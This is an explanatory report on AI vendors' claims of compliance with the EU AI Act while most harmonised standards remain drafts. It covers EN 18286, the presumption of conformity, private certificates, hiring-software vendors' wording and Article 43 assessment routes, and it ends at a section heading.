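# AI vendors' claims of regulatory compliance before the standards exist

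## What do standards do in the AI Act, and which are still missing?

A compliance claim is a vendor's public statement that a product or company meets a law or technical standard. It may be a sentence on a website, a badge, or a downloadable document. Vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims mainly about the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it has been taking effect in stages since February 2025.

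The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk systems, those in a use or product category, such as hiring or medical devices, where errors can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the party that places a system on the market under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally. The duties are worded broadly. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure or test method. Lawmakers left that detail to technical standards, most of which are still drafts in early December 2026. So when a vendor states that its hiring tool complies with the Act, there is, on most points, no agreed way to measure whether that is true.

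### Broad requirements and detailed standards

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Under the "New Approach", legislation sets only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. Three recognised private organisations write the standards: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) and ETSI (which works mainly on telecommunications). The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, some of them outside the EU. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that one of these three organisations writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

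Logging shows how much a standard can add to the law. Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from May 2026, turns that requirement into instructions. The provider first identifies the hazardous situations its system could create, then uses their characteristics to determine how traceable the system must be. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also lists types of event to record, such as signs that someone has substantially modified the system, and adds separate rules for remote biometric identification. Instructions like these would give an auditor much more to check a product against than Article 12 alone.

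Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may show by other means that its system meets the Act, but it then has to build the whole argument itself and persuade an authority that the argument is sound. Standards are attractive because they offer a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity, which arises only at the end of a long procedure.

### How EN 18286 went from request to citation

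One AI Act standard has completed that procedure: EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers. It began with a standardisation request, which the European Commission first sent to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before the Act was adopted, and replaced in June 2025 with a version tied to the final law. The Commission's published FAQ lists the subjects as risk management, datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A request sets out which legal requirements the standard should cover, but places no duty on vendors. The Commission later judges the finished standard against the request.

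Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission counted seven of its staff registered as observers, who advise on the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. A year earlier, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft that existed at the time.

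A draft carries the prefix "prEN" and has no legal effect. The cover of each draft states that the document "shall not be referred to as a European Standard" and may change without notice. Vendors who advertise alignment with a draft may therefore have followed text that differs from what CEN and CENELEC adopt.

The next stage is the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A JTC 21 presentation on the website of the Council of the European Union describes the enquiry as open to all interested parties. The draft on quality management reached this stage on 30 October 2025, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. A later entry for the same standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

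Adoption turned the draft into a European standard, which the national members then issue unaltered as a national one, but the standard did not yet have any effect under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said only that the Commission was expected to publish the reference later in the year. In July, BSI, the British standards body, described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", about three months before it did. If a standards body can confuse adoption with publication of the reference, software vendors who make similar mistakes are not necessarily being dishonest.

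The missing step was citation, the publication of a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's legal gazette, the Official Journal. Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses whether the text reflects the legal requirements and complies with the request. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Many web pages written before mid-October are now out of date because they state that no AI Act standard has been cited.

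If the European Parliament or a member state believes that a cited standard falls short of the essential requirements, it can lodge a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

| Stage | EN 18286 | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023, replaced June 2025 | None for vendors; sets what the standard must cover |
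| Draft sent to public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Adoption as a European standard | 12 July 2026 | None |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity |

### What the presumption proves

Under the presumption of conformity, a product that follows a cited standard is taken to meet the requirements that the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. A provider ordinarily has to demonstrate that it meets the law, but where the presumption applies, according to the European Commission, public authorities have to disprove conformity.

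The presumption of conformity is a strong but narrow advantage. It depends on the provider actually following the standard, so an authority's inquiry would start by checking the vendor's claim to do so. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex, usually labelled ZA, with a table that matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the Act. If a provision is missing from the table, the presumption doesn't apply to it, even if the standard discusses the subject thoroughly.

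EN 18286 covers Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says companies now have a clearer route to showing conformity with that article. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system, with written policies and procedures for regulatory compliance, design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents and several other matters. These rules govern how the organisation works. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system itself, and the Commission asked for separate standards on those. A provider of recruitment software that follows EN 18286 can therefore invoke the presumption of conformity for how it manages testing, but not for the accuracy of the software, the quality of the training data or the arrangements for human oversight.

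Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system that Article 9 describes, but the harmonised standard on risk management is still a draft. A provider can set up the organisational framework now, but it has to choose and defend its own method for risk management, one of the main components.

Vendors often cite ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. It gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, including with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The European Commission states that the standard's goals and definitions do not match that requirement, and that this is why it asked for a new European standard. A company may still have good reasons to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and some of the work may carry over to the new standard, EN 18286.

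### Self-declaration, certification and accreditation

Compliance claims also differ in who vouches for them. A self-declaration is a party's own statement that its product or conduct conforms, with no outside check required. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria. Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent to certify, so a vendor can hold a certificate from an accredited body without being accredited itself.

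None of these is the same as the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard has the presumption whether or not anyone has certified it, although a certificate would help prove that it follows the standard. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, even from an accredited body, carries no presumption because the Commission has not cited that standard under the Act. The Act has its own checks for high-risk systems, which range from internal control, where the provider assesses itself, to examination by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

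Sellers can market certification before a standard is final. One web shop sells CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence*, which carries the usual cover warning that it is not a European standard. On the same page, under the heading "Get Certified", the shop invites readers to connect with accredited certification bodies "for this standard" and shows sponsored listings for three large certification firms. The listings look generic and do not show that any of the three certifies against the draft. A certificate against the draft would be a competent opinion about a text that may since have changed.

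### The drafts that remain

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. They also missed the revised deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's research service counted one published harmonised standard, EN 18286, in its update of 21 October 2026 and described the rest as still under development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, gives the reference numbers of several drafts.

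| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Under development |
| Datasets | 10 | Under development |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Sent to public enquiry 28 May 2026; not adopted |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | 13 | Under development |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | 14 | Under development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Under development |
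| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Sent to public enquiry 7 May 2026; not adopted |

The drafts depend on one another, so counting the missing standards understates how serious the delay is. The logging draft incorporates parts of three other documents as requirements: EN 18286, the risk management draft, and a planned European version of an international standard on AI system logging. It takes its definitions of harm and hazard from the risk management draft, and those definitions affect the decision about how long to keep logs. Until the risk management draft is final, a provider cannot know exactly what the logging standard will require.

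Providers will also have a good deal of discretion once the standards are published. According to CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, techniques for protecting AI systems are more mature for some types of system than for others. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows the provider to use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Two providers could both follow a final version of this text and have rather different defences, so a buyer could not tell from a claim of conformity which defences a product has.

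Other documents from the same committee can look more authoritative than they are. JTC 21 is preparing CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a report on how the standards fit together. According to its abstract, it contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity. EN 18274:2026, on the competences of professional AI ethicists, is already a full European standard, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

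The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Faster drafting and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay by shortening their procedure. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the group completes a draft, the regular working groups receive it for information and final comments, and it then goes to public enquiry. If the enquiry result is positive, the standard is published without a formal vote. JTC 21 starts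 work on the next version immediately after publication and addresses the enquiry comments in that version.

CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and they kept the public enquiry, the stage most open to outsiders. But under this route a first edition can appear with unresolved objections on record, and a second edition may follow fairly soon. A vendor's claim to meet one of these standards will mean little unless the vendor specifies the edition.

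The standards were meant to be available by the last quarter of 2026, but the cybersecurity and logging drafts look likely to miss that target. Their catalogue entries list forecast publication dates of 12 January 2027 and 30 May 2027, respectively. These forecasts can be off by months. When EN 18286 was at enquiry, its forecast date in the same catalogue was 31 January 2027, and it was published about half a year earlier than that. It was then cited three months after adoption. If the logging standard is published on its forecast date and the Commission also takes three months to cite it, providers will have the presumption of conformity at the end of August 2027.

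Lawmakers, meanwhile, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply.

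According to the second recital of the regulation, the reason was that standards, national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks were all delayed, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". So the EU's legislators accepted that providers would struggle to meet the high-risk requirements without standards. A vendor that claims, before the standards exist, that its high-risk product already meets those requirements in full could be right, since standards are voluntary and a careful provider can work from the text of the Act. But it would have had to solve by itself a problem that lawmakers thought serious enough to justify a delay of sixteen months.

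If the logging forecast above is right, providers would have about three months between the standard's citation and the December 2027 date. The risk management standard has no recorded enquiry date and could leave them less time. The legal duty applies even if a standard comes too late.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it issues itself. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity. They are harder to set aside than a standard, because a provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In September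 2025, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider using them to replace deficient AI standards. Doing so would settle the meaning of a compliance claim sooner, but it would move technical drafting from a committee of specialists to the Commission, which has mostly kept out of such work under the New Approach.

### Who can see how the standards are written

The Ombudsman's question was part of a wider inquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained in July 2025 that the public could not see who was drafting the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' interests, and the minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups. The complaint drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016),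 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, which the standards bodies otherwise sell. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court has not decided whether the same interest covers minutes and lists of participants.

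The European Commission answered that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity. It monitors the process and reviews the outcome, but has no power over technical content as long as the text complies with the law. When the campaigners asked for documents, its staff replied that they had none showing the experts' affiliations.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to do what it can to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office made the request public two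 days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The findings support the view that a cited AI standard has passed a real public check, but they leave most of the complaint about the drafting stage unanswered. Companies that sell AI systems can send experts to JTC 21 and may later advertise conformity with the text those experts helped to write. This is normal in standardisation, because industry has much of the technical knowledge, but without lists of participants an outsider cannot judge how far companies' involvement has shaped a particular requirement. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission. A change in the law could go further, and there is now an opportunity to make one. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal to replace the regulation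 that governs requests, citation and formal objections.

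## What do AI vendors claim about compliance?

Vendors of hiring software have a particular reason to claim compliance, because their products are high-risk under the AI Act and employers' lawyers have started to ask about them. Some of these vendors say a product already meets the Act, and others say it is "ready" or will comply in time. Many claims, in hiring and elsewhere, are only that the product helps the customer comply, that it has a private certificate, or that the company is certified to some other standard.

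No one appears to have published a systematic count of these claims, so the examples below show the types of claim but not how common each one is. The closest academic work is a conceptual paper, *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026), which sorts misleading statements about AI into types. One type is promoting "Responsible AI" without governance or controls behind it, but the paper does not measure how often companies do this.

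### "Compliant", "ready" and "aligned"

SafeHire AI, a recruitment tool with no named company behind it, uses the boldest wording. Its web page *EU AI Act Compliance*, from about April 2026, says the tool "meets EU AI Act high-risk obligations by design". A table on the page matches articles of the Act with features of the product, but some of the matches are poor. Article 10 covers the quality of the data used to train and test a system, including possible bias. The table matches it with "Data never leaves your hardware", which protects candidates' privacy but has no bearing on whether the training data was representative. For Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, the table lists "Four local AI models, no external dependency" and no accuracy figure. The match for Article 12, an automatic log of each analysis, is better. SafeHire AI might still comply with the Act, but the table is weak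 evidence that it does.

SHL, a large hiring-test company, makes a similar claim in a slogan and a more careful one further down. Its *What is the EU AI Act?*, which it wrote or revised after lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, includes the line "Compliant today, confident tomorrow." When SHL addresses whether it complies, it says that it designed its assessments "to align with the requirements" on providers. It also warns that no vendor can obtain an "EU AI Act certificate" for a hiring tool, and advises caution about any claim to have one. That advice is useful, but a buyer who reads only the slogan sees a stronger claim than SHL makes in its answer. SHL also writes that employers "bear the primary responsibility for ensuring compliance", although the Act places most of the high-risk duties on providers, including SHL.

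"Ready" is a less precise claim. Workday, a large American vendor of HR and finance software, wrote in an undated blog post, apparently from the first half of 2026, that it was "already operating to an EU AI Act-ready standard". No standard of that name exists. Workday is referring to its own internal programme, which checks AI systems against the Act's list of high-risk uses before launch, requires human decisions at critical points and keeps logs. In the same post, Workday supports timelines that match "the availability of necessary technical standards", effectively acknowledging that some were still missing.

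Two smaller vendors describe full compliance as still to come. TestGorilla writes, "We're not claiming full compliance yet" in *What the EU AI Act means for how you hire*, which dates from before August 2026. It lists what it has in place, such as an AI management system and new contract terms, and what it is still finishing, including a formal audit process for its AI features, so buyers can later ask about each item. Teamdash, which sells recruiting software, promises to be "fully compliant once the act comes into full effect". Its undated statement describes the Act as not yet in force, so it probably dates from before August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties, which in effect also postpones the date by which Teamdash promised to comply fully.

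"Aligned" is an even weaker claim. Jobma's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Compliance* describes a video-interview platform "designed to align" with the Act, and CometHire's *AI Data Trust Center* offers details of how its hiring product aligns with it. The word can describe a clause-by-clause comparison or merely a shared concern for fairness. Jobma does specify that its AI features are off by default and that recruiters can edit the scores. Its page ends with a disclaimer that the text is not legal advice and that customers should review their own obligations.

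### Helping the customer, or falling outside the rules

Other vendors sell tools and services to help companies comply. Enzai's *EU AI Act* advertises a platform that keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, assesses them against the high-risk categories and stores the evidence. That claim can be true even if every system in the inventory breaks the Act, because software can also record failed tests.

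Complaix, a small vendor of similar software, goes further and promises "conformity packages your competent authority will actually accept", though it can only predict what the authority will decide.

Some sellers of compliance services use legal terms loosely. Bastion's *EU AI Act Guides* ends with the question "Ready to get EU AI Act certified?", but SHL tells buyers they cannot get that certification for a hiring tool. DEKRA's *EU AI Act Accreditation* offers support through "every stage of EU AI Act accreditation", but accreditation is for certification bodies, so a company that wants to sell an AI system would not normally seek it. DEKRA is a large testing and certification group, so small sellers are not the only ones who confuse these terms.

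A vendor can also claim that the heaviest rules do not apply to it. ConnectGRC offers a spoken test of competence in governance, risk and compliance work, and classifies it as "a limited-risk system in its current form" because, it says, the scores are advisory and candidates choose whether to share them. It adds that the same engine would become high-risk if an employer used it for hiring. This careful claim depends on what customers do, so it could become false without any change to the software.

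A system's legal classification can also change. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, and Enzai reports that draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026 tightened that exemption. A vendor that relied on it in 2025 may need to recheck its system's classification.

### A certificate for the company: ISO/IEC 42001

Several vendors support their claims with a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies, Sartoretto (2025) says that the standard requires policy, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool".

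An auditor would ask whether a hiring-software company has made someone responsible for AI risks, whether it assesses those risks by a set procedure, and whether it acts on the results. The auditor does not measure how accurately a model ranks candidates or whether it rejects more women than men. If the company passes the audit in January and releases a new scoring model in February, the certificate stays valid even though no outsider has examined the new model. Evidence about the organisation can therefore support a claim about its product but is not enough to prove it.

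Marketing often blurs the difference between certification and accreditation. On 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation", though it had received a certificate. It also announced an independent attestation that it follows the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Workday names its outside assessors, Coalfire and Schellman, so buyers can at least see who did the checking.

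The ISO certificate and the NIST framework are weak evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. According to Techzine's *Workday is well prepared for the EU AI Act, who will follow?* (2026), Workday believes they "provide sufficient assurance" and no longer saw the August 2026 deadline as an issue. The article, which draws on an interview at Workday's Dublin office, reports this with little challenge. But the European Commission does not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a match even for Article 17, the part of the Act closest to it.

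Certification bodies also have an interest in generous readings of their certificates. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) reports an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a British defence supplier, and readers could easily take the headline to mean that BSI had certified the supplier's AI. In November 2025, BSI wrote that such certification demonstrates that organisations' "AI systems are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically", a conclusion about systems drawn from an audit of the organisation. BSI also cited a survey in which 26% of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. If that figure is roughly right, buyers will see many more of these certificates.

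### Private certificates sold for the AI Act

Other certificates name the AI Act itself. Before the Act was adopted, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues distinguished private labels from certification under the law in *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a white paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Anyone can set the criteria for a private label, and there is no common procedure for the examination, but a label still counts as a certificate if an independent party does the checking. The white paper lists better quality and public image as the benefits of a private certificate, and attributes legal certainty only to assessments under the law.

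CertifyAI's *The Independent AI Agent Certification Platform* offers certificates of "EU AI Act conformity" for AI agents, starting at $99 a month. The customer answers ten questions based on Articles 9 to 15 and uploads evidence. Automated tests then check for leaks of personal data, biased answers and weak refusals. CertifyAI says a human reviewer also validates the evidence, but its price list leaves human review out of the $99 plan. That plan still includes a public certificate for any agent that passes.

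CertifyAI does not name an operating company on the page or explain its certificate's legal standing. It advertises the certificate as a way to "demonstrate conformity to regulators" and avoid fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those maximum fines apply to the practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. The questionnaire covers other articles, which carry lower maximum fines.

Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* describes a seal confirming that a product "is in compliance with regulations". Nemko is a testing and certification group that has operated since 1933. The seal's seven criteria follow the subjects of Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, from risk management to cybersecurity. Nemko's experts review documents and processes, which takes 10 to 12 weeks for a high-risk system, and the mark is valid for two years with annual checks. They do not test the model for bias, accuracy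 or explainability, or run full penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the product. The mark is therefore evidence that the vendor has procedures for testing accuracy, but it does not show how accurate the product is.

Nemko describes the legal status of its AI Trust Mark more precisely in its technical material than in its sales text. *An introduction to the AI Trust Mark* (Fernández, 2025), a slide deck for Nemko Digital, states in a footnote that a customer who needs compliance with a specific AI regulation will require "an additional verification step with an accredited body". A diagram in the same deck places ISO/IEC 42001 at the organisation level and the AI Act at the AI system level, and presents the mark as a bridge between the two.

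Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice*, a report on a webinar of 20 November 2025, describes the mark as evidence a provider can use later, in its own assessment or before a notified body. That is a reasonable use for the mark, and a much smaller claim than "in compliance with regulations". At the time, Nemko was in the process of becoming a notified body.

Nemko gave its first AI mark to a Samsung service that diagnoses appliance faults remotely. *The first certification of AI granted* (Nemko, 2026) announced the mark on 4 May, along with a Korean certificate called AI+, and presented the two as proof that the service meets international standards for performance, reliability, transparency and governance. Nemko's mark involves no performance testing, and Fernández Peñalver's *The AI Trust Mark* (2026) describes AI+ as built on the principles of ISO/IEC 42001, so the basis for the performance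 claim is unclear.

A private mark can be based on tests of the model itself. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (January 2026) describes independent tests showing that a company's model and data were "performing as reported". Such tests give direct evidence about a product, but they compare it with the vendor's own figures, so a model could pass and still fall short of what the Act requires.

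AIA Cert has the most official-looking background of the three schemes sold for the Act. Its owner, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy (ECCP), also runs Europrivacy, a seal that EU data protection authorities have approved under Article 42 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. ECCP's *AIA Cert* presents the newer scheme as a way to "assess and certify compliance with the major AI regulations", and lists the AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and the OECD's AI principles, though the OECD principles are not a regulation. A Europrivacy post for the Act's second anniversary on 1 August 2026 mentioned the new standard EN 18286 and offered AIA Cert as a way to "provide evidence of compliance through certification".

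ECCP's page mentions Europrivacy's official recognition but does not state what legal effect an AIA Cert certificate has under the AI Act. Other descriptions of AIA Cert are more modest. Europrivacy's *Certification Schemes* calls Europrivacy the "official" European seal and describes AIA Cert as certifying compliance with "key principles related to artificial intelligence". Tassone (2026), who works for an official ECCP partner, writes in *Preparing for the AI Act* that AIA Cert can support an assessment of "AI Act readiness" in areas such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, and that certification is voluntary. Buyers should not assume that the approval of Europrivacy as a data protection seal extends to AIA Cert.

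### Why vendors speak before the standards exist

TestGorilla reports that procurement and legal teams already question vendors about the EU AI Act. In October 2025, Törn, chief product officer at the hiring-software vendor Hubert, published a checklist in *Questions to Ask Recruitment Software Vendors for EU AI Act Compliance* and suggested that employers add it to their tenders. The checklist includes a request for "compliance documents or certifications", such as the CE mark (the EU's product conformity mark) or a conformity assessment. At that time the Commission had cited no AI Act standard, and the high-risk duties were ten months away. A vendor that answered "not yet" was being accurate but could have lost points to a competitor with a compliance badge.

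AI vendors may lose customers over regulatory concerns. College Recruiter's *Under the EU AI Act algorithmic scoring is legal* (2026) quotes an industry source who saw three large customers leave a recruitment platform in one quarter after lawyers pointed out its high-risk classification. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company. Most of the other evidence of procurement pressure comes from firms that sell hiring software, certificates or advice, and they benefit if buyers and vendors believe the pressure exists. Still, they probably know what their customers ask for. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark Global Framework Webinar* lists a "visual representation of compliance for marketing purposes" among the things clients want. Workday's chief corporate affairs officer, Chandler Morse, told Techzine that readiness is one of the "rare ways to differentiate yourself".

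Vendors also have a good reason to start work early. Fernández Peñalver (2025), in *Why Waiting for AI Standards Could Cost You*, compared the Act with the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, where many companies waited for harmonised standards and then found that implementation took far longer than they had expected. Fernández Peñalver also wrote that the Act's "deadlines are fixed", but lawmakers moved them eight months later. Preparing early still makes sense despite that mistake, but it is a reason to collect evidence and fix weaknesses, which a vendor can do without claiming to comply.

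*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) gives the most detailed account of vendors' position. It draws on interviews with 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Some legal technology companies put the annual cost at €200,000 to €300,000. Most interviewees thought that a single technical standard typically takes 12 months to implement. A vendor under pressure from customers can get something to show them by buying a year of CertifyAI's cheapest plan for $1,188, roughly one per cent of the €100,000 estimate.

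Kilian and colleagues expect voluntary certification to "become the norm" even for products that are not high-risk, because companies want to be on the safe side and reassure their customers. Some legal technology firms they interviewed also saw a commercial advantage, hoping that meeting the high-risk standards would strengthen clients' trust. The interviews were about standards rather than advertising, and 23 organisations are too few to represent the market. Kilian also runs CertifAI, a German AI testing company unconnected with CertifyAI, and Ebel works there, so both stand to benefit from demand for certification.

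The companies they interviewed did not know what evidence would demonstrate compliance, particularly on bias and robustness, which may explain why so many claims concern procedures. One manufacturer said it could document how it had developed its AI systems but was unsure which methods of validating their performance would be acceptable. Until the standards on accuracy and robustness specify acceptable methods, a vendor can more easily get a certificate for its processes than for its product's results.

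## Who checks a high-risk AI system, and what changes without standards?

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, and in most cases the provider carries it out alone. The private certificates that vendors advertise are not this assessment. A vendor of hiring software, for example, can examine its own product, sign a declaration that it complies and start selling without outside review, even if standards are missing. For biometric systems such as face recognition, however, missing standards can oblige the provider to bring in a notified body.

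### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the Act assigns each type of high-risk system to a procedure. Lawmakers rewrote part of the article in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the full article.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Effect of missing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider alone | None on the procedure |
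| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has applied cited standards | A notified body becomes compulsory |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | Can close a self-assessment option that depends on standards |

For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, Article 43 requires internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The provider can pay an outside firm for advice or testing, but it cannot replace internal control with a notified body's assessment. SHL was therefore right to warn buyers about "EU AI Act certificates" for hiring tools.

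The biometric category covers remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. A provider of such a system may choose internal control if it has applied standards the Commission has cited or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. It must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, or if it has applied only part of a standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body only for the restricted part.

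In early December 2026, a provider of emotion recognition software could not meet the condition for assessing its own system. The condition concerns the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which EN 18286, the only cited standard, does not cover. This may change before the duties start to apply in December 2027. Article 43 does not spell out what happens if the Commission has by then cited standards for only some of those requirements. A cautious provider would plan for assessment by a notified body until standards cover all of them.

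AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Under the new text from the European Parliament and Council, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are compatible, but while the AI standards are missing, manufacturers seem to lose the option of avoiding an outside assessment, which the second rule is meant to protect.

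The amendment also took machinery out of this group. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some systems will not be assessed at all. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without a conformity assessment as long as it left the design alone, though few software companies do that for long. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

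### How a provider assesses itself

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Lastly, it checks that its design and development process and its monitoring of the system after sale match that documentation. The annex prescribes no tests or pass mark, and the provider does not submit its findings to anyone for approval.

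Nearly everything therefore depends on the technical documentation, often called the technical file. Under Annex IV, it must cover the risk management system, the human oversight measures, changes made to the system over its life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. A company whose software ranks job applicants might measure how often the ranking agrees with experienced recruiters, or how well the people it ranked highly later performed in the job. The two measures could give very different results. Until a standard on accuracy exists, the company chooses the measure, decides what score is good enough and judges whether the system has reached it.

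The file normally lists the cited standards that the provider has applied. If the provider has applied none, Annex IV requires "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the requirements, along with a list of other relevant standards and specifications. That list may include ISO/IEC 42001 or a draft European standard. A provider that has applied no cited standards follows the same procedure but has more to write and defend.

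Under Article 42, a system can be presumed to meet some requirements even without the AI standards. If the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it, the system is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires data to fit that setting. This would help a vendor that sells in Spain and used data from Spanish applicants, but it would not settle whether the data was biased. A system can similarly be treated as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it has certain cybersecurity certificates or complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

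Smaller companies may also use a simplified form for the technical file, which the Commission has to produce and notified bodies have to accept. The form reduces the paperwork, but the requirements for the system stay the same.

### The declaration, the CE mark and the register

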